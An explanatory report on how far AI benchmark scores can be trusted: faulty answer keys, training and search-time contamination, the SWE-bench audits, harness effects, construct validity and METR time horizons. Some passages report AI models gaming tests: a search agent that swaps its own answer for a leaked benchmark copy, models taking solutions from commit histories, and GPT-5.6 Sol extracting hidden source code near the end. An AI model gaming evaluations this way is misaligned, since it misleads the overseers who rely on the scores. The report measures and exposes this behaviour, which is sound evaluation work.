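FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, did one of several audits of HLE. It used one of its agents and outside experts to check the 321 chemistry and biology questions that have no images. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted around 30% of the official answers and supported around half. The remaining fifth depended on interpretation. FutureHouse then released a smaller, vetted set of questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

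Ríos traces the errors to HLE's rule of keeping only questions that leading models got wrong. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, and 50 of them have a wrong answer key. If models correctly answer 80% of the other 950, the rule keeps the 190 they get wrong. It also keeps nearly all of the 50 faulty questions, because models almost never give the same wrong answer as the key. The finished test has about 240 questions, and the share that are faulty has risen from 5% to about 21%.

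Later versions of *Humanity's Last Exam* give a lower estimate, based on the HLE team's own review. Experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in biology, chemistry and health, and with 15.4% across the whole test. With a single reviewer per question, the 18% rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's result. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many experts must object before an answer counts as wrong. If every disputed answer is wrong, HLE's noise ceiling is about 85% overall and, on FutureHouse's figures, about 70% in chemistry and biology.

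*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions, accepting 668 unchanged, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. Many of the revisions corrected only the worked solution, which isn't scored, so not all 1,143 revised questions had wrong answers. The 689 uncertain questions are a bigger problem, because they make up 28% of the test and nobody knows what a perfect score on them would be.

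One revised question is about speculative decoding, a way of speeding up a language model. A draft model proposes the next word, and a target model accepts it with probability min(1, P_target / P_draft), where P_target and P_draft are the probabilities the two models give the word. The question asked for the expected acceptance rate if the same model is both draft and target. The two probabilities are then equal, so the rate is exactly 1. The official answer was "less than 1", on the grounds that graphics chips compute the two slightly differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to 1. An engineer who has watched such a system run might defend the old answer, so even when the derivation takes one line, whether an answer is wrong can depend on what the question meant.

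The corrections raised every score. On the questions without images, Gemini 3 Pro rose from 40.4% to 48.2% and GPT-5.2 from 33.4% to 43.3%. Where Zhai and colleagues had changed the question or the official answer, GPT-5.2 rose from 14.4% to 52.5%. The models' ranking stayed the same. GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 45 to 36, so errors in the answer key caused some of the overconfidence measured on HLE, though most of it remains.

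There are two reasons for caution about the size of these gains. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those tested. They also used AI models to flag suspicious answers and suggest repairs. This method catches an error in the answer key more easily when models disagree with it than when they make the same error, so the revision probably favours models somewhat, even though experts made the final decisions.

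FrontierMath had a similar problem that took longer to discover. Epoch AI at first found errors in about 1 in 20 problems when mathematicians re-checked a random sample. Later, when estimating how many of the problems AI models could solve, it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% and assumed 10% to be conservative. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June it released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. In Tier 4, 19 of the 50 problems needed correction or removal.

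Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch AI's posts, reports that scores rose across the board after the fixes and the rankings stayed broadly similar. If the fatal errors flagged in May were real, the noise ceiling of the old version was about two thirds, so by the 80% rule it could never have become saturated, however good the models were.

Finding a mistake in a very hard problem can take about as much skill as solving it, and few people will spend days re-solving a problem that somebody else has already checked. So the ceiling of a very hard test may stay unknown until models are good enough to help find the mistakes.

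A known ceiling also helps identify suspicious scores. A model that scores well above the ceiling must have reproduced many of the answer key's mistakes. It may have made the same errors as the people who wrote the questions, but it more likely had seen the answers.

### Mastery, or a test that has run out

Akhtar and colleagues say that saturation, where scores bunch near a test's ceiling, may mean that models have mastered the task if the test is valid and measures a clearly defined ability. If the test is too short, too easy or too narrow to show the differences that remain between models, saturation means only that the test is no longer useful for comparing them.

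The questions that models still miss are the best guide to what a saturated score means. A score of 96.4% on GPQA Diamond leaves about seven wrong answers out of 198. If the leading models all miss the same seven questions and agree on a different answer to each, the answer key is probably wrong and there is nothing left to master. If they miss different questions, they are making slips. If the missed questions cluster in one branch of chemistry, the models have a weakness that the overall score hides.

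Testing a model on new questions of the same kind is a further check, since a model that has mastered the task should do as well on those. A model can get a perfect score on a short test and still fail some problems of that kind. If we treat the 41 private Tier 4 problems as a random sample of such problems, GPT-6.1 Sol's perfect score is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of about 7%.

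Mastering a test also means mastering only its task, which for GPQA Diamond is answering multiple-choice questions. Akhtar and Reuel consider saturation most dangerous on tests with known validity problems, because it makes people wrongly confident that they know what models can do.

A saturated test can also mislead by hiding progress. Someone who followed only GPQA Diamond from late 2025 onwards might have concluded that progress had nearly stopped, but scores on the corrected Tier 4 rose about fivefold in roughly the same period.

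## How much of a high score could come from leaked answers or the test set-up?

Wrong answer keys mostly push scores down. Four other things can push a score up without making the model any better at the work:

- Test items in the training data. Developers train models on text from much of the web, which can include a benchmark's questions and answers. The model may then produce an answer without working it out.
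- Answers on the web during the test. An agent with a search tool may come across a copy of the benchmark and take the answer from it.
- Training aimed at the format. A developer can train a model on thousands of new questions that resemble a benchmark's. No answer leaks, but the model gets better at that kind of question and perhaps at little else.
- A harness fitted to the test. People can write instructions, tools or memory systems that suit one benchmark, so the score includes some of their work.

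*Contamination* means exposure to test questions, answers or close variants, whether in training or during the test.

### Looking for test items in the training data

The most direct check compares the training text with the test. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a report Anthropic published with the model, describes three filters it used on the training text. The first removed documents with five or more exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark, which works for multiple-choice tests like MMLU and GPQA. The second, for longer test items, split documents and tests into overlapping sequences of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) and removed any document with more than 40% overlap. The third removed documents with a *canary string*, a unique sequence of characters that some benchmark makers put in their files so that developers can find and exclude them.

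Anthropic's staff then searched the data by hand and found low levels of contamination for many benchmarks, including HLE. This is some evidence, for only one company's model, that HLE scores did not rise merely because the questions were public.

The filters still missed some items, including a problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The task was to find the probability that a random set of divisors of 2025 has 2025 as its least common multiple, then add the numerator and denominator of the reduced fraction. Of the 32,768 possible sets, 27,904 qualify, which gives 109/128 and an answer of 237. Claude mistakenly subtracted 1 from 27,904, so its fraction could no longer be reduced and its sum should have been 60,671, but it still wrote 237. Anthropic then found rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers in the training data. A canary string can't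 catch copies like these, because people who rephrase a question rarely copy the string too.

Outside researchers can't see the training data, so they search the web for the test questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) checked 513 MMLU questions this way and flagged 13.8% of them. It flagged a question if the search results contained the correct answer word for word and more than 30% of the question's eight-word runs. This method misses paraphrases, and a page on the web may not have been in a model's training data. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found that between 1% and 47% of the questions in each of six multiple-choice tests had leaked. Models scored much higher on the leaked questions in two of the tests, but the leaks made little difference on MMLU.

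Other methods don't require access to the training data:

| Method | What the tester does | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a test item | Gives the model part of an item and asks for the rest | A model may have learned from an item without being able to recite it |
| New or altered versions | Writes fresh questions, or changes the old ones, and compares the scores | The new version may be easier or harder than the old one |
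| Questions dated after training | Uses exams or events more recent than the training data | Older questions may be very similar, and the new ones soon become old |
| Private sets | Keeps the questions off the web | Anyone with access can leak or exploit them, and outsiders can't check them for errors |

*Benchmark Contamination*, a web summary of part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic found most of the question-and-answer pairs from CharXiv Reasoning, a benchmark about charts in scientific papers, in its training data. Anthropic changed the questions or images to make 100 new items of about the same difficulty. Mythos Preview and two rival models all scored higher on the altered items, so memorised answers probably added little to their scores. However, the altered items may have been slightly easier, which could hide a small effect. Anthropic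 left out the score for MMMU-Pro, another test with images, because it couldn't make equivalent versions of the questions.

A new exam avoids the problem of matching difficulty to an old one. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, from the same website, the model scored 97.6% on the 2026 US mathematical olympiad, held after its training data ended. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 scored 42.3%. Mythos Preview could not have memorised these problems, though its training data could have included decades of similar ones.

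### Answers found during a search

An agent that can search the web may find a public benchmark's answers online. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) ran three search agents from the company Perplexity on HLE, GPQA and SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. They logged every source the agents retrieved and checked these for copies of the tests on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. The agents found copies with answers for about 3.4% of the HLE questions and for 1.9% to 4.2% of the GPQA questions. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, saw that the copy gave a different one, and submitted the copy's answer.

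Agents might find copies of easier questions more often. To rule this out, Han and colleagues reran the same questions with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, the leak added only about half a point to the overall HLE score. Even if the agents would have failed all of these questions without the leak, it would have added at most 3.4 points.

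Search as a whole had a far larger effect, roughly tripling the HLE score of Perplexity's Deep Research agent. Scores fell when Han and colleagues excluded pages newer than the benchmark, so some of that gain may also come from leaks on other sites. Neither restriction made much difference on GPQA. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, so the 3.4% may not apply to them.

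Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for leaks across the whole web. They used six sets of mostly medical questions and ran most of their tests on Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research agent. They used a separate model to judge whether the pages the agent retrieved contained the answer. The pages did for nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older test, but for only 3 of 149 questions from HLE.

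Wang and colleagues say that leaks can inflate scores by up to 4% on the HLE questions. The agent scored 24.8% on all 149 questions, and 20.8% on those where its search results included no links to sites likely to host test material. This gap matches their figure, but it could also be because the second group of questions was harder. The agent answered all three leaked questions correctly, so without those leaks it would have lost at most two points, while search added more than nine in total.

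Frequent leaks may also barely change a score. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical test. It scored 99% with search and 97% without. Anthropic also found that leaks barely changed a score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. A system of several Claude Opus 4.6 agents reached 11 answers in unintended ways. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran those questions again, the agents still got eight right, and the overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

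Models can also answer some search-test questions without searching. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) gave older search tests to eleven models without search tools. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp from memory, according to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*. This isn't necessarily contamination, since the model may have learned the facts from ordinary web pages, but it makes BrowseComp a poor test of searching. *LiveBrowseComp*'s own test uses time-bound questions to avoid this problem.

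### The SWE-bench audits

Leaked answers and faulty tests both affect scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench. Its makers chose bugs that programmers had already fixed in 12 public Python projects, and they hide the tests from the model. Some of these tests were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems and published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

By February 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

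- In 35.5%, the tests demanded implementation details that the problem did not mention.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem did not ask for.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

In one problem, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the bug report, so a working fix that uses a different name fails.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3, and amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark. If all 82 were impossible to solve without inside knowledge, the highest fair score would be about 84%, which would explain why progress had slowed.

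GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem statement did not clearly specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that a later version of the software had introduced that parameter.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question a chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem, over 15 turns, to see what they could recite. All three reproduced fixes or exact problem details for some tasks. Gemini needed only a problem's ID number to reproduce the new code and the lines where it belonged. GPT-5 had seen the official fixes and might have given them away, so OpenAI used another model to check for that and then reviewed the published examples by hand. OpenAI didn't report how many problems each model could recite, so readers can't work out from the audit how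 many points exposure added.

Faulty tests lower scores and exposure raises them, but the faults also make exposure more useful. An excellent programmer who has never seen the official fix will probably fail the `get_annotation` problem, while a model that has memorized the name can pass it. As a result, the benchmark partly measures memory near the top of the scale.

Claude Mythos Preview later scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, according to *Section 6*, another part of the web summary. It therefore failed about 30 problems. Even if all of those were among the 82 faulty problems, it still passed about 50 faulty ones. It may have inferred some of the required names from each project's naming conventions, or memorized them.

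Anthropic had Claude compare each fix with the official one and estimate the probability that the model had memorised it. Mythos Preview kept its lead over other models however strictly Anthropic filtered out suspicious fixes, which is good evidence that copying did not produce the lead. The method is worse at detecting partial memorisation, because if a model recalled only a function name and wrote the rest itself, its fix would share little else with the official one.

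OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer signs of exposure and no model that could recite a complete fix. Pass rates for leading models on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, counted 200 of these as broken (27.4% of all the tasks), and software engineers counted 249 (34.1%). *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit on the forum LessWrong, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable as written.

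Some of the faults in SWE-bench Pro raise scores. In 9.4% of the tasks, the fault the engineers named most often was tests that let incomplete fixes pass. In the other broken tasks, about a quarter of the benchmark, the main fault usually made a fair attempt more likely to fail. A model that scored 80.3% must still have passed some of those tasks, possibly by copying solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code.

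### Access to FrontierMath and training for the format

A private test can still leak through the people who can see it. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to many of the solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this when OpenAI announced in December 2024 that o3 had solved about a quarter of them. Critics objected that a company should not hold the answers to a test that it uses to advertise its models. Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

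Such a promise still allows other uses of the problems. A company could try several versions of a model on them and release the one that scores best. It could also study the problems and write thousands of similar ones to train the model for the test's format.

The usual checks for contamination can't detect training on a test's format, because that training also raises scores on new questions in the same format. A better check changes the format, for example by asking for a proof instead of a number, but a lower score might only mean that proofs are harder. Training on new mathematics problems also teaches a model real mathematics. Format training mainly misleads people who take the score as evidence of something broader, such as the ability to do research.

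OpenAI had 28 of the private Tier 4 problems, so unless it has since received more, it had never seen at least 13 of the 41 in the corrected set. GPT-6 Astra missed only one of the 41, so it solved at least 12 that OpenAI did not have. Memorised solutions therefore can't explain most of its score. In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro also beat GPT-5 Pro on the original set, despite OpenAI's access.

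### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things, and a model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. It got them with different harnesses and published them on the same day.

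Its Standard harness is the same for every company's models. The model can keep notes from one turn to the next, but it has to decide what to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses the conversation when it grows long. The scores depend on the harness and on how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
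|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different levels of reasoning effort. At maximum effort, the harnesses' scores differ by 36 points. Astra scored far higher with the Provider Adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning.

OpenAI had already argued for this kind of set-up in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model had to work out the game again on every turn without the plans behind its earlier moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages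 instead of dropping them, the score rose to 38.3%.

OpenAI uses both settings in its own products, and neither contains hints about the games. A human player also remembers the plan from one move to the next. The harness that produced the 99.9% score is therefore fitted to the model more than to the test, so the higher score is the better estimate of what Astra can do in normal use. That run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best Standard run.

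ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness for fair comparisons between companies, and believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Many reports ignored the difference between harnesses and compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points this out and admits that TNW had made the same mistake. On the Standard harness alone, the increase is still very large, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

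Either way, the result is good evidence that Astra can explore and plan in an unfamiliar setting. However, ARC Prize says that the games, which have fixed rules and goals, do not represent how open-ended the real world is.

Set-up affects other tests too. On Anthropic's internal search benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 74.8% alone and 87.0% when it could delegate searches to copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A poor set-up can also hide ability. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, tight limits on computing resources disrupted up to 13% of runs, mostly because the test environments ran out of memory.

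### Problems with no known answer

An answer can leak only if somebody already has it. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in graph theory. If a proof like this is correct, leaked answers can't explain it, unless an older paper contained the proof and nobody noticed. A better harness can't explain it away either, because its memory and tools may help a model find a proof but don't contain one. People could still have supplied key ideas, so such a claim needs a record of who contributed what.

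## Do models that pass expert tests also succeed at research tasks with a fixed score?

A benchmark with a perfect answer key and no leaks can still be a poor guide to research ability. It also needs *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the ability its scores are taken to show. In social science, a construct is a quantity that nobody can measure directly, such as intelligence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats the capabilities of language models as constructs too.

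For a question-and-answer score to measure research ability, four things must hold:

- Answering the questions takes the skills that research takes, including judgement about what to try and when to stop.
- Models answer by using those skills, and not by some other route.
- Models with higher scores are also better at research. Psychologists call this *convergent validity*.
- The scores follow research ability more closely than they follow other abilities, which is *discriminant validity*.

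GPQA and HLE fall short on the first point because their makers accepted only questions with a settled answer. The other three points require evidence, which benchmark makers often don't provide. For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks. *One Capability or Many* (2026) reports that only 53.4% of these came with any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models.

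### Why a correlation is weak evidence

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. *One Capability or Many* cites Ilić and Gignac (2024), who compared 591 models on twelve tests and found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. They also found a general factor behind the scores, which correlated at about 0.6 with model size, measured in parameters.

An exam score may be a poor stand-in for research ability, even if the two are correlated across language models. A model's size and training could raise both its exam and research scores, though the two may depend on different skills. Similarly, primary school children with bigger feet read better because feet grow and reading improves with age. If size and training explain the correlation, it could break down as soon as a developer trained a model specifically for exams.

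A correlation between exam and research scores also doesn't show how high the research scores are. If every model's research score were a tenth of its exam score, the correlation would be perfect, but the best model would still fail at least nine research tasks out of ten.

### FrontierScience: closed questions and research sub-problems

OpenAI's FrontierScience benchmark allows a direct comparison because it has an Olympiad track of closed questions and a Research track of more open-ended ones, both in physics, chemistry and biology. Former medallists and coaches from international science olympiads wrote the Olympiad track (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *FrontierScience*). Its public set has 100 questions, each answered with a number, a formula or a short phrase.

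Professors, postdoctoral researchers and doctoral candidates wrote the Research track. Its 60 public problems resemble sub-problems from a PhD researcher's work and should each take at least three to five hours. GPT-5 grades answers using a rubric that divides ten points among items such as deriving a particular equation. A score of at least seven counts as a success.

The table includes models with a score on both tracks. The Decoder reported most of the launch scores. The 2026 scores come from two pages on the tracking website Wizwand, *Scientific research reasoning on FrontierScience Research* and *Scientific olympiad problem solving on FrontierScience Olympiad*.

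| Model | Olympiad | Research | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% | Under 1% | The Decoder |
| Grok 4 | 66.2% | 16% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71% | 18% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.2 | 77% | 25% | Wang and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73% | 23.3% | Wizwand, May 2026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.7% | 20% | Wizwand, May 2026 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 74% | 33.4% | Wizwand, May 2026 |

Across these seven models, the correlation between Olympiad and Research scores is about 0.86. Without GPT-4o, which is much weaker than the rest, it falls to about 0.5. Seven models are too few for a precise estimate, but they show that the correlation can be high across a wide range of models even when the Olympiad score is a poor predictor of which of the best models will do better on the Research track.

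Every model also does far worse on the Research track. Strong results on closed questions don't fully carry over, but the size of the drop is a poor measure of how much research skill the models lack. An answer that earns six points out of ten gets no credit, so a model could get more than half of every problem right and still score 0%. Wang and colleagues expect the Research track to have the lower noise ceiling, and they have not tested people on either track.

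The rubrics can also reward reconstructing a finished piece of research more than doing a new one. One sample problem asks how changing certain nitrogen atoms in the ring of a phthalocyanine, a type of ring-shaped dye molecule, affects the molecule's properties, and which method of synthesis makes the change possible. The rubric gives a point for describing one particular reaction, which the question doesn't name. A chemist who proposed a different workable route would presumably lose that point.

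The harness may matter as much as the model. Wizwand's *Scientific Research on FrontierScience Research track* lists GPT-5.4 at 53.3% in a harness called EvoMaster and 18.3% in another called OpenClaw. (The 53.3% may be an average of rubric points instead of a pass rate, so it isn't safe to compare with the scores in the table.)

OpenAI's launch tables for GPT-6 Astra omit FrontierScience but include Terminal-Bench Science, a science version of the command-line test Terminal-Bench. Claude Fable 5 beat Astra on HLE with tools, 63.8% to 57.2%, but scored only 21.4% on Terminal-Bench Science, where Astra scored 64.6%. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol scored within 1.4 points of Astra on GPQA Diamond but only 22.4% on Terminal-Bench Science. These are OpenAI's own tables, but gaps that large are good evidence that expert exam scores can't be used to rank models for scientific work on a computer.

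### Reproducing papers, winning competitions and inventing methods

Six benchmarks test agents on tasks from machine learning, the field that produces language models. The descriptions in the table draw on Anthropic, *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), and two papers about research agents, *ScienceFlow* (2026) and *FML-bench* (2026).

| Benchmark | What the agent has to do | What determines the score |
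|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench | Rerun a published paper's code on its data | Whether the paper's results come out again |
| PaperBench | Replicate 20 AI papers | A rubric |
| MLE-bench | Enter 75 data-science competitions, with 24 hours and one graphics chip for each | The share of competitions in which the entry earns a medal |
| RE-Bench | Carry out research and development tasks from frontier AI | The result reached as time passes |
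| PostTrainBench | Give a language model the further training that makes it useful | Results on seven tests, compared with a model trained to follow instructions |
| MLS-Bench | Improve one component of a machine-learning system, in 140 tasks | The result compared with the best human methods |

CORE-Bench is the easiest of these because the original researchers have already written the code. Anthropic reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the benchmark fifteen months later.

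The competitions in MLE-bench come from Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions from a dataset. An agent has to prepare the data, choose and train a model, and submit its predictions. *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science* (2026) explains that the benchmark compares the result with the human leaderboard. The reference agent, which ran on OpenAI's o1-preview, won medals in 16.9% of the competitions. *ScienceFlow* reports that a system called AIBuildAI had reached 63.1% by August 2026. It used a manager agent to direct designers, coders and tuners across seven parallel attempts. Much of this gain could come from the harness, because a whole team of agents produced the 63.1%.

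Neither OpenAI's tables for Astra nor Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* has a score for PaperBench, RE-Bench or PostTrainBench, so it is hard to tell how close models now are to the maximum scores on these tests.

MLS-Bench is the closest of the six to research on new methods. An agent may change only the component under study, such as the objective that a model learns to optimise. It can't alter the scoring code or win by making the model bigger. It sees the code of at least three strong human methods, and its own method has to work in at least three settings. The scoring has three steps:

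1. On each measure, the worst human method gets 0 and the best gets 50. Where the measure has no natural limit, a method that doubles the best one's lead over the worst gets 80.
2. A weighted average of the measures gives a score for each setting.
3. The geometric mean of the settings gives the score for the task. With three settings, this is the cube root of their product.

The last step penalises methods that work in only some settings. For example, scores of 50, 50 and 10 have an ordinary average of 37 but a geometric mean of 29.

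The best human methods average 42.6 on this scale, not 50, because different methods do best on different measures and settings. Agents had 20 actions and three test runs per task. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 36.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro 34.9 and GPT-5.4 27.8. Lyu and colleagues conclude that agents remain far from reliably surpassing human methods.

That is true of the averages, but Claude beat the human methods by 50.1 to 41.3 in optimisation and by 45.6 to 41.7 in robotics. The comparison also favours people, because the human scores come from the strongest methods researchers in each field have produced, while the agents had three tests and no web access. All three models are also older than GPT-6 Astra.

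The agents' behaviour is stronger evidence of a weakness than their average score is. Experts who read the submissions found that agents mostly recombined parts of the human methods available to them. The agents rarely added new components, and usually didn't explain why those components should help. Lyu and colleagues also ran a version in which agents could divide a fixed amount of computing between small trial runs and larger ones, as researchers have to. Of the five models, only GPT-5.4 did better when it could do this.

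*Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports more favourable results. Its agents tried to beat the best published results on 25 machine-learning tasks from science. The best agent improved on them by 14.7% in forecasting carbon, 11.2% in identifying crops from images and 1.5% in classifying short-lived astronomical events. Picking the best agent for each task inflates these figures somewhat. The two studies are still consistent, because this one tests whether agents can apply engineering routines to unfamiliar projects, which doesn't require a new general method.

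### Two experiments at Anthropic

Models have become good at engineering tasks such as the training-code task, in which Claude speeds up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. If the original code took 100 minutes to run, the human's version would take 25 minutes and Mythos Preview's version would take just under two minutes.

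Anthropic warns that the 52x figure depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and recommends using it only to compare results on the same task. It doesn't mean that Claude could train Anthropic's next model 52 times faster. Even on the same task, the human figure of 4x is for one working day, and Anthropic gives no figure for a person who works for a month. The rise from 3x to 52x on one task is still very large. But after every change, Claude could measure exactly how fast the code ran and check that it still worked, which is a great advantage that researchers often lack.

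Anthropic's second experiment was much closer to research. Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Success had a floor and a ceiling. The floor was how well the weak supervisor does on its own, and the ceiling was how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. The score was the share of the gap that a method recovers:

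share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In roughly a week, two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling. The agents recovered 97%. For example, if the floor were 60% accuracy and the ceiling 80%, the human method would reach 64.6% and the agents' method 79.4%.

The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other. They worked for 800 hours in total, about ten times as long as two people working full time for a week. The computing cost about $18,000, so a company could easily afford to give them the extra time.

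However, the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents may have overfitted their method to the small experiment, or the method may stop working at scale. Lyu and colleagues saw overfitting on MLS-Bench when they ran automated searches that had access to only two of three settings. Scores on those two settings held steady or rose, while performance on the hidden one fell.

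People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The agents met part of the standard for open-ended research, since they chose the hypotheses and experiments, but they did not have to decide what evidence would settle the question. This mattered because the 97% score made the problem look solved, but trying the method on a larger model showed that it wasn't.

### METR's time horizon

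A medal rate of 63% and an MLS-Bench score of 36 have no common unit. METR's *time horizon* expresses results in hours of human work instead. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define it as the time people typically take on tasks that a model completes with 50% success. It works like this:

1. Professional software engineers attempt each task, usually about four times in all. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's human time.
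2. The model attempts each task several times, and a program marks every run as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve to the results: ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t. Here *t* is the human time, *p* is the model's chance of success, and α and β are numbers fitted for each model.
4. At a 50% chance of success, the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β).

Suppose α is 4.8, β is 0.6 and *t* is in minutes. The 50% horizon is then 2⁸ = 256 minutes, or a little over four hours. The 80% horizon on the same curve is 52 minutes. The calculation doesn't use the time the model itself spends working.

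Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that in 83% of cases a model either passed all its runs of a task or failed them all. So if a model has a 50% horizon of four hours, it's more accurate to think that it can reliably do about half of four-hour tasks and can't do the others than that it has an even chance at each one.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Anthropic puts the more recent pace at roughly every four months. The trend is more trustworthy than the individual horizons, because the human completion times are rough. For 29% of the tasks, METR had too few valid human attempts, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

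*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Equal jumps in the horizon may also represent unequal progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people two to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI models. A model can therefore go from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 with a fairly small improvement, while the next tenfold rise, to five hours, requires a much larger one. They see no reason to assume that the relation between human time and difficulty will stay the same for tasks longer than those METR has used so far.

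### Why the time horizon became unreadable in 2026

METR began to run out of long tasks. In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or more, from 14 to 31. But only five took 16 hours or more, as The Decoder noted. To estimate a model's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it passes. Once a model passes most of the longest tasks, its estimated horizon is longer than the tasks tested, and a few runs can change the estimate a lot. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

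GPT-5.6 Sol added another problem in June 2026, because METR detected more cheating by it than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The horizon depends almost entirely on what METR does with such runs:

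| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

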